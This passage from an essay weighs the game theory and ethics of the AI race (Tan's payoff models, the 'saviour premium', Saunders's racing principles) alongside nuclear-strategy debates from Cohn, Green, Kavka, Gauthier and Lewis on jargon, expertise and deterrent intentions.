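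To illustrate Tan's result, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of working safely. If it works, it is worth 100 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other side. If it fails, each side loses 1,000. Deploying it costs 10 in either case. The side that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130, while a side that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Going first is better by 70, although both sides would be better off if nobody deployed.

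If each side loses 10,000 from a failure instead, the figures are −1,930 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 70. The loss from the disaster cancels out because both sides suffer it whoever causes it. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which a side deploys even though it expects a net loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse.

The result follows from the alternative Tan gives each side, which is to follow a rival that deploys anyway. In the table from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the loss from catastrophe cancels out in the same way in the column where B builds. Tan's model has no column where B pauses. Tan defends this choice by saying that the paper is about a race already under way, and contrasts it with a RAND model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In that model,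 the two sides choose before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

Tan shows that fear of a shared disaster won't restrain a country that is sure its rival will deploy, but assumes rather than proves that the rival is sure to deploy. Tan notes that the race between America and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, and says this is consistent with the model. The race could also have sped up because leaders didn't believe the warnings.

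### Whether the rival would race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no country's interest. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety research and for laws and institutions to adapt. Even AI that did what its owners wanted could lead to tyranny, or to a preventive war by a country that feared falling behind.

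They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. A rival could steal the system, sabotage the data centres, or be only a few months behind. After these changes, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint. But if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race, so these numbers alone don't justify restraint.

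Their better argument is that one country's choice influences the other's, which a table of independent choices leaves out. If the United States races, China may conclude it must race too. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a real race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their leading models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the claim that China will build it anyway could help cause China to do so.

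Katzke and Futerman (2025) add that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to build it, then rivals also have a motive to go to war before anyone gets it. They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, which is the situation Tan models. They think no rival is that certain to race, and that a country has ways to change a rival's mind. One is to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This might buy time for safety research, but if data centres became hard to hack, the only credible threat left would be missile strikes, which could lead to nuclear war. They prefer international agreements on testing and monitoring.

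### "Somebody else would do it" as an excuse

Some developers make a moral version of the argument, saying they should build superintelligence because they would be more careful than their rivals. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates the "saviour premium". If a developer thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, going first cuts the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 50 if the disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, and 500 if it counts as a loss of 10,000. The people most afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest, even if all three sincerely believe it.

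The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar predicament in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought George could rightly refuse. In his view, people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and a moral theory asks too much if it requires George to abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that the most useful choice.

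Williams did not show that George would be wrong to accept the job. Someone might reasonably take it to slow the research down. But George would still be making the weapons, and he would have to answer for that even if his replacement would have been worse.

An AI company has a weaker excuse than George. He would fill a post that somebody else would fill anyway, and he would do less damage because he would work less eagerly. The founders of a new AI company add a competitor to the race, and they can influence the rest of the industry only by keeping up with it. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The excuse is stronger for an engineer who joins a large company with plenty of other applicants.

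Jonathan Glover examined the reasoning more generally in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have qualms, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a share in a large harm counts in proportion to its size, even when nobody could notice that share by itself.

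The same goes for small additions to a risk. If one company's work raises the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the change is far too small to measure, but in a world of 8 billion people it adds 8 million to the expected number of deaths. In this case, calculating expected value makes an easily overlooked responsibility more visible, the opposite of what critics of calculation fear.

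Glover had less sympathy than Williams for people who refuse just to keep their own hands clean. He thought the direct consequences give little reason to refuse if a replacement would do exactly the same thing. But he also thought that people who use this argument tend to overlook side effects, including the example they set. These effects could be large in a race, because when companies say the race can't be stopped, they are partly referring to each other's decisions to continue.

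In TIME in 2023, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and Bob might go for it. Grace also warned that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal about which company wins, while most people have little reason to. A payoff table that treats a country as a single player hides this difference, so "we have to race" can mean that the race is good for the people taking part.

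William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after spending three years there preparing for AI that is smarter than its creators. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he says someone is racing if they justify doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people on the grounds that it improves their chance of winning and that the world is better off if they win. By his definition, a company can be racing even if it has no effect on how fast its rivals go.

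This makes the justification easier to test. Saunders thinks that anyone who relies on it should write down in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close their rivals are, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of the race, and seriously try the alternatives. He holds up the physicist Joseph Rotblat as an example to follow. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get an atomic bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, although their original reason for joining was gone.

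By Saunders's account, OpenAI did poorly on this test. He saw no serious attempt to follow these principles, apart from one unsuccessful effort to find an alternative to racing. Employees' objections did have some effect, however. When OpenAI was drafting a policy on dangerous systems, the first version did not say whether the company would release a system in the most severe risk category. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others objected, and the company promised not to release such a system unless it could reduce the risk. Saunders left soon afterwards and is not a neutral witness, but he gives the company credit for the promise.

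Describing the incentives becomes an excuse when people use it to avoid questions they could answer. "China will build it anyway" is a prediction, and anyone who relies on it should have evidence about what China is doing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so a company that believes it is in this situation should welcome rules that bind everyone. If it fights such rules, it either has other objections to them or would rather race.

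The record on this test is mixed. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed that companies share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and that the leading companies coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Amodei has called for binding regulation modelled on aviation's, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But when California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic persuaded legislators to drop a proposed government body that would have advised on the most advanced systems. Saunders thought Anthropic should have tried to improve the body instead. He was harsher about OpenAI, which opposed the bill without proposing any amendments. A company can honestly object to a particular bill, but if it objects to one bill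 after another, it helps preserve the incentives it complains about.

### The case for studying incentives

Defenders of formal analysis can reply that blaming developers does little good. If the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that stops out of conscience may only give its lead to a less scrupulous one. The Chair Ethics and AI says that its argument for a moratorium is "not a moral appeal", because moral arguments "have consistently failed to move the strategic needle". On this view, analysts do more good by working out how to change the incentives.

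In Tan's example where going first is better by 70, neither side would gain by going first if a treaty gave the other side at least 44% of the winner's 100. A government could also make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for it. With a 20% chance of failure, a penalty of 350 that fell only on the side that deployed would cancel the advantage of 70. Tan proposes collecting the money before deployment, since nobody could collect it after an extinction, and keeping it if the company deployed without an independent safety certificate. Nobody could pay a penalty large enough to make the companies weigh the full harm of global ruin, but Tan thinks that smaller penalties would still discourage some recklessness.

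Formal analysis can also reveal a way an agreement might fail that an appeal to conscience would not. Tan argues that monitoring would calm a race in its early stages, because each side could see that the other was years away. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a country that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the benefits.

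But the Chair Ethics and AI separates incentives from morality too sharply. Its evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control includes open letters and a 2023 statement on extinction, which were partly moral appeals. A government's incentives also depend on whose losses it counts. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side counts only its own. If each also counted the other's gains and losses at half the weight of its own, winning would be worth half as much, because half of the rival's loss would be subtracted from the gain, and catastrophe would be one and a half times as bad. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, the risk of catastrophe needed to make a pause possible would fall from 10% to about 3.6%. If each side counted the other's people equally, winning would be worth nothing, and any risk of catastrophe would be enough.

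## Technical language and who is heard

Analysts may listen only to people who talk like them, so an outsider who notices that a payoff table leaves out the other side's losses may not be able to get them added. Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes this problem in nuclear strategy. Cohn found that the experts treated moral objections, and even questions in ordinary English, as signs that the speaker was not an expert. She also found that learning to talk as they did changed how she thought.

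### Cohn's year among defence analysts

In the summer of 1984 Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control. The lecturers were civilian strategists who moved between universities, think tanks and government. Cohn found many of them charming, funny and decent, and wanted to know how such people could discuss nuclear war so calmly. She spent the next year at the university's centre on defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, talking with analysts and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

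What struck her first was the vocabulary.

| Analysts' term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Clean bomb | A bomb that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation |
| Countervalue attack | An attack on cities |
| Collateral damage | Human deaths |
| Reentry vehicle | A nuclear warhead |
| Surgically clean strike | An attack that supposedly destroys weapons or command centres and little else |
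| Fratricide | The destruction of one warhead by another from the same side |

Some of these terms are misleading as well as bland. Cohn cites government estimates that a "surgically clean" attack would kill between 2 million and 50 million people. She also heard a lot of sexual and domestic imagery. An officer on a submarine invited visitors to "pat the missile", and crews called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm". Cohn warned against inferring anyone's motives from such images, which come from a wider culture. She was more interested in how the images made the work bearable.

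Then she learned to speak the language herself and enjoyed it, because the acronyms were snappy and knowing them made her feel like an insider. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her. She thought this was partly because her effort went into decoding terms, and partly because the terms suit people who plan to use the weapons. She contrasts an account of an atomic bombing, in which hairless, faceless figures scream in the dust, with a general's description of a "nuclear environment" that would disrupt communications. Someone who has only the general's vocabulary can't describe what the bombing did to people.

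Cohn had long believed that expert language serves to keep outsiders from being heard, so she tried asking her questions in plain English. However well informed the questions were, the men responded as though she were ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", she got long, elaborate discussions, but she could no longer say some of what she wanted to. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The analysts thought of moral questions as separate and outside their expertise, though nobody claimed that these questions were unimportant.

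### Counting weapons instead of people

Cohn came to think that blunter words would not solve the problem, because the strategists reasoned about weapons, not people. Her main example is a 1985 article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer about a world in which every missile carries one warhead. An attacker needs roughly two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. In Krauthammer's words, "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". Cohn pointed out that about a thousand nuclear bombs would have just exploded in the victim's country, while the attacker's country was untouched.

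The result reverses when each missile carries ten warheads. If each side has 100 such missiles, an attacker can destroy all of the enemy's by firing 20, and still has 80. Analysts therefore said that such missiles "give you the incentive to strike first".

A strategist could fairly reply that this arithmetic is meant to prevent war. It gives both governments a reason to scrap ten-warhead missiles, which would make everyone who lives near a silo safer. Counting weapons is also a sensible way to work out whether one side could disarm the other. But it can't show how much a government would want to attack, because that depends on what the government hopes to gain and how much it minds killing people. Analysts left that moral question out of the discussion, without deciding to, when they used "incentive" to mean a ratio of surviving weapons.

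### How Cohn's thinking changed

After a few weeks Cohn stopped noticing the language. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realise with horror that she had been discussing military reasons as though the moral ones weren't enough. Sometimes she worked hard to reach an insight, then recognised it as something she had known before she arrived.

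Cohn's account describes lost moral attention as well as exclusion from discussion. It is striking because she had expected the abstraction and resolved to resist it. She concluded that nobody with influence will listen to critics of nuclear policy who refuse to learn the language, but that critics who do learn it may start to think like the people they criticise. They may end up comparing ways to base a missile when they had meant to ask whether anyone should build it.

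Cohn doubted, however, that the language drove policy. She suspected it was more often a "gloss" used to justify decisions governments had made for entirely different reasons. The history of counterforce fits this suspicion, since the Air Force embraced the strategy mainly to compete with the Navy. If Cohn was right, critics who master the jargon may gain less influence than they expect, and reforming it would change few decisions.

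### Larkin's reassessment and the limits of one observer

In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Colleen Larkin (2025) describes a similar change from inside the profession. She read Cohn's study in 2016 as a student at Wellesley, a women's college, and saw the vocabulary partly as a challenge. She became a scholar of nuclear strategy, and has since caught herself getting frustrated when outsiders recoil from the jargon and drop out of the conversation, although she thinks recoiling is "probably the most normal response".

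Larkin is more forgiving than Cohn. She thinks people who work on nuclear war probably have to shut some of it out of their minds, much as Kahn said of surgeons, and that the vast majority of them want to reduce the danger. She no longer wonders how policymakers can think this way, because she has come to do it too. She also once watched nuclear experts argue over whether killing civilians in a "limited" nuclear war is moral, and calls the scene "the closest thing to a fistfight". At least some experts today evidently don't consider that subject outside their field.

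Her experience supports Cohn's, but it isn't independent confirmation, because she had read Cohn first and knew what to look for. Cohn's evidence comes from her own observations, mostly at one university centre. She rarely names the people she quotes, and she doesn't say how many conversations her test of plain English involved. By the time she switched to jargon, the analysts had also known her longer. They may have been reacting to an outsider, or to a woman in an almost entirely male profession, as much as to her vocabulary. A better test would have several people ask the same questions in both plain English and jargon. It would also compare other professions, since doctors and police officers use bland terms for terrible things too, and not all of them lose sight of the people involved.

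Cohn's report is more believable where it goes against her own position. She opposed American nuclear policy, yet she writes that she liked the strategists, enjoyed their slang and forgot about the victims. An insider, Bernard Brodie, also confirms part of her account. In 1973, by then estranged from other strategists, he wrote that the morality of acts of war was an unpopular subject among military men and their civilian associates, who tended to call it irrelevant or resort to "some convenient sophistry".

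Neither Cohn nor Larkin shows that technical language leads to worse decisions. Cohn watched teachers, analysts and students, not a president in a crisis. Larkin lists as an open question whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

### Green's charge that expertise concealed politics

Two decades before Cohn, Philip Green accused the strategists of using a claim to science in much the same way. In a 1964 essay in the magazine *Dissent*, he argued that the basic questions of nuclear strategy were not very hard. Apart from classified facts, any competent intellectual could understand a debate about how many weapons are enough or whether to be able to strike first, and the answers depend partly on what kind of world a person hopes to see. Yet Green thought a casual reader of the strategists would conclude that anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence must be biased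 or ignorant.

One of Green's examples is a remark by Albert Wohlstetter about the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists met to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter chided the early participants for posing as authorities on nuclear war when, as far as he knew, none of them had made an empirical study of military operations in one. Green replied that nobody had any data on nuclear war, so using computers did not make Kahn's studies more empirical than Bertrand Russell's opinions.

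Green made a similar objection to one of Schelling's experiments. Two people who could not communicate each had to divide $100 into two piles, one for each of them. If their divisions matched, they kept the money, and otherwise they got nothing. Most chose an even split. Schelling suggested that hostile governments might also settle on obvious stopping points without negotiating, such as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Green objected that the volunteers shared a culture and had no quarrel. The psychologist Morton Deutsch provoked something like real hostility in similar experiments and tentatively reached the opposite conclusion. Schelling's guess about nuclear weapons has held up well so far, because no country has used one in war since 1945. But the experiment could not establish it, and readers who thought it had were mistaking a political judgment about the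 Soviet and American governments for a laboratory result.

Green feared that this would damage democracy. If people can become recognised experts only by accepting a political position, those who reject it will find it harder to get a hearing. He also anticipated Cohn's dilemma. J. David Singer, a political scientist who favoured disarmament, used the deterrence theorists' own vocabulary to expose contradictions in their theory. Green thought that when Singer applied the same reasoning to disarmament, he ended up making a better case against reasonable proposals than for them.

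Green persuasively explains how a political choice can pass for a technical one, but his evidence comes from what strategists published. It shows how they presented themselves, not whether anyone lost a job, a grant or a meeting for disagreeing. Some questions did need experts, such as whether a navy could find enemy submarines. Peace researchers also used game theory to argue for very different policies, so technical skill did not commit anyone to the strategists' politics. Green's book on the subject, *Deadly Logic* (1966), was a publication of the Mershon Center's social science programme in national security, so at least one institution in the field was willing to print a fierce critic.

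Green thought scholars should take part in the debate by setting out the alternatives and separating the factual parts of a claim from the ethical ones.

### The values behind "existential risk"

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a charge like Green's against the academic study of existential risk. The most influential definition of the term, Bostrom's, covers both extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development, although the term sounds like a neutral name for the danger of extinction. Humanity could lose that potential by never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. By this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair life on Earth without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would the death of everyone in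 a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human, such as being cyborgs or digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the form of utilitarianism that also favours creating more happy beings. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is likely to be best for the very distant future. Someone who holds all three will think that if humanity stays comfortably on Earth, it loses almost everything it could have had.

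Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association got 760 responses, 90% of them from men, with a median age in the early thirties. These figures are suggestive at best. An association's membership is weak evidence of how many other people would accept its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody has measured this. They also grant that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that researchers who study a danger to everyone shouldn't rely on one unusual set of values, especially when readers can't easily see those values in the definitions. They want to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of whether, and why, that would be bad.

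The criticism applies better to Bostrom's definition than to most current warnings about AI. A person can worry that AI will kill everyone just by thinking that this would be very bad, which almost everyone does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that writers often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably, and proposes that "existential risk" primarily mean the risk of human extinction. That definition would remove most of the disputed values from the term.

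P(doom) has the same ambiguity. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a 10% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and a 5% chance that civilisation stays comfortable but never advances much further. The researcher's P(doom) could be 5%, 15% or 20%, depending on which of these futures they count as doom. That is a moral judgment, and a listener who hears only the number can't tell how the researcher made it. The abbreviation also sounds half-joking. Cohn noticed that strategists joked about the president's airborne command post, which they called "kneecap", and she thought the joking helped them take a dubious idea seriously. A jokey name for outcomes like human extinction may help people raise the subject, but it may also get them used to the idea.

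### "Alignment" as a euphemism

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A critic can call the word a euphemism because it sounds wholesome but doesn't specify whose goals the system will serve. A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would be aligned in this sense. "Misalignment" also covers harms as different as a chatbot flattering its users and a system killing everyone.

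A more serious worry is that the word "alignment" narrows the discussion. Someone can work for years on how to align superintelligence without asking whether anyone has the right to build it. Cohn similarly noticed that she was thinking about good and bad nuclear weapons instead of whether there should be any.

However, a technical term isn't a euphemism just because it leaves something out. Researchers need a word to distinguish a system that fails to do what its makers want from one that does what they want when their aims are terrible. "Alignment" is useful for that, as long as people remember that it's only part of what would make AI safe or good. To show that the word shuts out moral objections, a critic would need evidence like Cohn's, such as meetings where people who asked "aligned with whom?" lost standing.

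The public record suggests that people in AI can still ask whether to build superintelligence at all. Employees of leading companies have petitioned for an international slowdown, and Saunders says OpenAI changed a draft safety policy after staff objected. By contrast, Cohn describes nuclear analysts who had trouble even saying "peace". The people who objected in AI may still have harmed their careers.

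### Blunt warnings and respectable ones

Many people who warn about AI avoid euphemisms like "collateral damage". Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Hubinger talks about AI killing all humans. But someone can talk bluntly about death without discussing who has the right to risk it. Kahn wrote openly about 160 million dead Americans, and his critics still thought he had left out the main moral questions.

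In a 2025 essay, *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*, Soares urged people who fear AI to say what they really believe, even to policymakers. He thought listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so a person who mentions extinction apologetically invites others to dismiss it. The essay is evidence that frank speech has influential supporters. It also implies that many people had been toning down their views, presumably because they expected bluntness to hurt them.

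Dario Amodei's remarks suggest what the disadvantage might be. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

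The complaint about evidence, if it is true, is fair to make against any argument. The complaint about tone is closer to what Cohn described, because it gives listeners a reason to discount a speaker before considering what the speaker says. Someone who sincerely believes that everyone may die will find it hard not to sound apocalyptic. (Nuclear strategists, by contrast, used religious language about themselves, calling their own circle "the nuclear priesthood".) But Amodei was not trying to keep the danger out of the conversation, since his essay is itself a long public warning. He may well be right that a calmer tone persuades more officials. Soares and Amodei disagree about how to get people to listen to warnings about a danger that both take seriously, and neither has offered much evidence about what works.

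### Whether optimists and pessimists disagree about values

If experts were excluding moral objections or hiding moral premises, one might expect a conflict of values beneath the technical arguments about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such a conflict in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. A September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

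Koçak and colleagues used several large language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. The models sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also filled in unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and had the models find where each pair disagreed. They were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

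On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs, excluding those from the same speaker, and found that the conclusions conflicted in 82%. The table shows the average make-up of the arguments in these conflicting pairs and of their root disagreements.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
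| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Values came up in these arguments more often than the two sides disagreed about them. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

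The method can detect conflicts of values. About a third of the disagreements over whether AI companions are good for human relationships were about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds such companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but thought real human contact was preferable.

The dispute about AI risk may be mainly factual. If so, better evidence about how AI develops could bring the two sides closer, and critics who suspect a hidden moral disagreement are mostly wrong. Alternatively, speakers may disagree about values without saying so. Across all the interviews, 42.5% of the value premises were unstated, compared with about 9% of the claims about present facts.

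Koçak and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. Their method includes unstated premises, so silence doesn't automatically count as agreement. They also cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk argued for months. It too found that the experts differed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of how the world works, even though they had plenty of time to bring up their values.

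The second answer is better than the first. When a language model supplies a missing premise, it tends to supply one that makes the argument coherent. For an argument about extinction, the obvious premise is that extinction is bad, so both sides will appear to agree. The model is less likely to supply a precise view about how much risk is acceptable or whether future generations count. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the later classification of disagreements. Podcast guests are also an unusual group. Fridman's show leans towards science and technology, and people who think the main issue is who has the right to build AI may seldom appear on it.

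The choice of conclusions matters even more. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether people can control it, so a difference in values explains little of their disagreement. Values matter more when the conclusion is about what to do. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate many jobs, but they disagreed about whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms, which is a question about fairness. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, people who agree on every probability can still reach very different decisions because they differ on which people to count.

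Experts may disagree about the size of the danger mostly for factual reasons and still disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Suppose two interview guests both put the risk of extinction at 5%. One would accept a risk of up to 10% to cure most diseases, and the other no more than 0.1%. The first might call AI's risks manageable while the second calls them alarming, and each might defend that judgment using only forecasts. An interviewer could expose the difference by asking both what risk they would accept, for what benefit, and on whose behalf.

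## Intention and consent as limits on calculated risk

Asking how much risk someone would accept, and for what benefit, treats risk as a matter of outcomes. Many people think it also matters what the person imposing the risk intends and whether the people exposed to it have agreed. A calculation of expected deaths includes neither. Philosophers argued about intention during the Cold War, mainly over nuclear threats. The argument about consent is also old, but AI has made it more pressing.

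### A threat that would be wrong to carry out

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff, so the country has to intend to retaliate, even though retaliation would kill millions of innocent people.

Suppose Country B is considering an attack that would kill 50 million civilians in Country A. If A retaliated, it would kill 60 million civilians in B. The chance of an attack is 1% if A sincerely intends to retaliate and 10% if it does not.

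| | Chance of attack | Expected deaths in A | Expected deaths in B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A does not intend to retaliate** | 10% | 5 million | 0 | 5 million |
| **A sincerely intends to retaliate** | 1% | 0.5 million | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |

A's intention to retaliate lowers the expected number of innocent deaths by 3.9 million. But if B attacks anyway, 50 million people in A die whatever A does next. Retaliating would raise the toll to 110 million and save nobody. Someone who judges by outcomes will therefore approve of forming the intention but condemn acting on it.

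The rule Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle forbids the intention too, because it holds that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. It would forbid the intention however much that intention lowered the chance of an attack, even to one in a billion. Most people accept the rule in ordinary life. A would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack before he can act seems just as bad as one who succeeds. So does a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, even if the neighbour stays polite.

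Kavka, who first published the paradox in 1978, came to think that the rule needs an exception. An intention usually matters because it leads to an act. But an intention to retaliate can also deter the enemy, in which case nobody retaliates. A person can form it while strongly hoping never to carry it out. Kavka assumed that outcomes should decide the matter when enormous losses are at stake, when people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and when there is at most a small risk of having to do something evil, but he did not assume that only outcomes count.

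Other philosophers kept the rule. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), thought a country that retaliated would be morally little better than its attacker, because "two wrongs do not make a right". James Sterba compared deterrence to a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman would rather not shoot and the threat will probably work, but making it is still wrong. Kavka replied that this gunman isn't preventing a grave injustice. If you had stolen the money from him and he needed it for an operation to save his child's life, the threat would no longer be clearly wrong. This is a good answer to Sterba's comparison, but it doesn't refute Kenny, because better results won't persuade someone who thinks no result can justify intending a massacre.

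In Kavka's other paradoxes, a good and rational person who knows that retaliation would be wrong can't decide to intend it, any more than most people can decide to believe something they know is false. To deter the attack, such a person would have to hand the decision to somebody vengeful, build a machine that retaliates automatically, or become a worse person. Critics of the nuclear strategists feared that the work would dull the strategists' consciences, but in Kavka's case someone might have a duty to dull their own conscience. He noticed that people tend to admire most the person who sincerely tries to do this and fails.

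### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox in 1984 by defending retaliation itself. His argument was about rationality rather than morality, but it has the same structure. MacIntosh (1991) sets out the steps in *Retaliation Rationalized*. If intending to retaliate is the best way to avoid an attack, the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend to do something they know would be irrational. So retaliating must also be rational, even though it does no good once the attack has happened.

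Kavka answered with a puzzle about a toxin. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very ill for a day. They can tell whether you have the intention, and they pay in the morning, before you would drink the toxin. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once the money is in the bank, you have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that it can be rational to form an intention and irrational to carry it out.

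MacIntosh describes another objection, from Mark Vorobej. Gauthier wanted people to adopt whatever disposition serves their aims best and then act on it. A disposition to retaliate serves them best before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate serves them best afterward, so by Gauthier's own standard they should change their disposition once they are attacked.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew the argument. He compared two dealings between neighbouring farmers. In one, a farmer gets help with the harvest by sincerely assuring a neighbour of help in return. Keeping his word means extra work, but he is still better off than if he had never given it. In the other, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops helping with it. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, the farmer has no usable lane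 and is worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier now thought it was therefore irrational to carry out an ordinary threat that had failed. He called the change "somewhat embarrassing" but was not altogether unhappy about it.

He allowed that a policy can be worth having even if following it sometimes does harm. A company that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. It is hard to see how a country that had just lost 50 million people could be better off for having a policy of retaliation, unless its threats had already saved it from something worse.

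David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka, arguing that forming an intention and acting on it are different, so one can be right and the other wrong. He saw no need for a single verdict on American officers if they had really formed an intention to retaliate. They would be benefactors for protecting the country, he wrote, and fiends for being ready to massacre people who had no say in their government's attack.

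But Lewis did not believe the officers were in this position. After a nuclear attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or stop the war, so nobody could know that revenge was the only reason left to retaliate. Officers could therefore intend to retaliate only if retaliation would be right, and Lewis thought this intention was frightening enough to deter anyone. He feared that philosophers would discuss the paradox because it was fascinating, that people would then mistake it for reality, and that it would contribute "nothing but mischief" to public debate.

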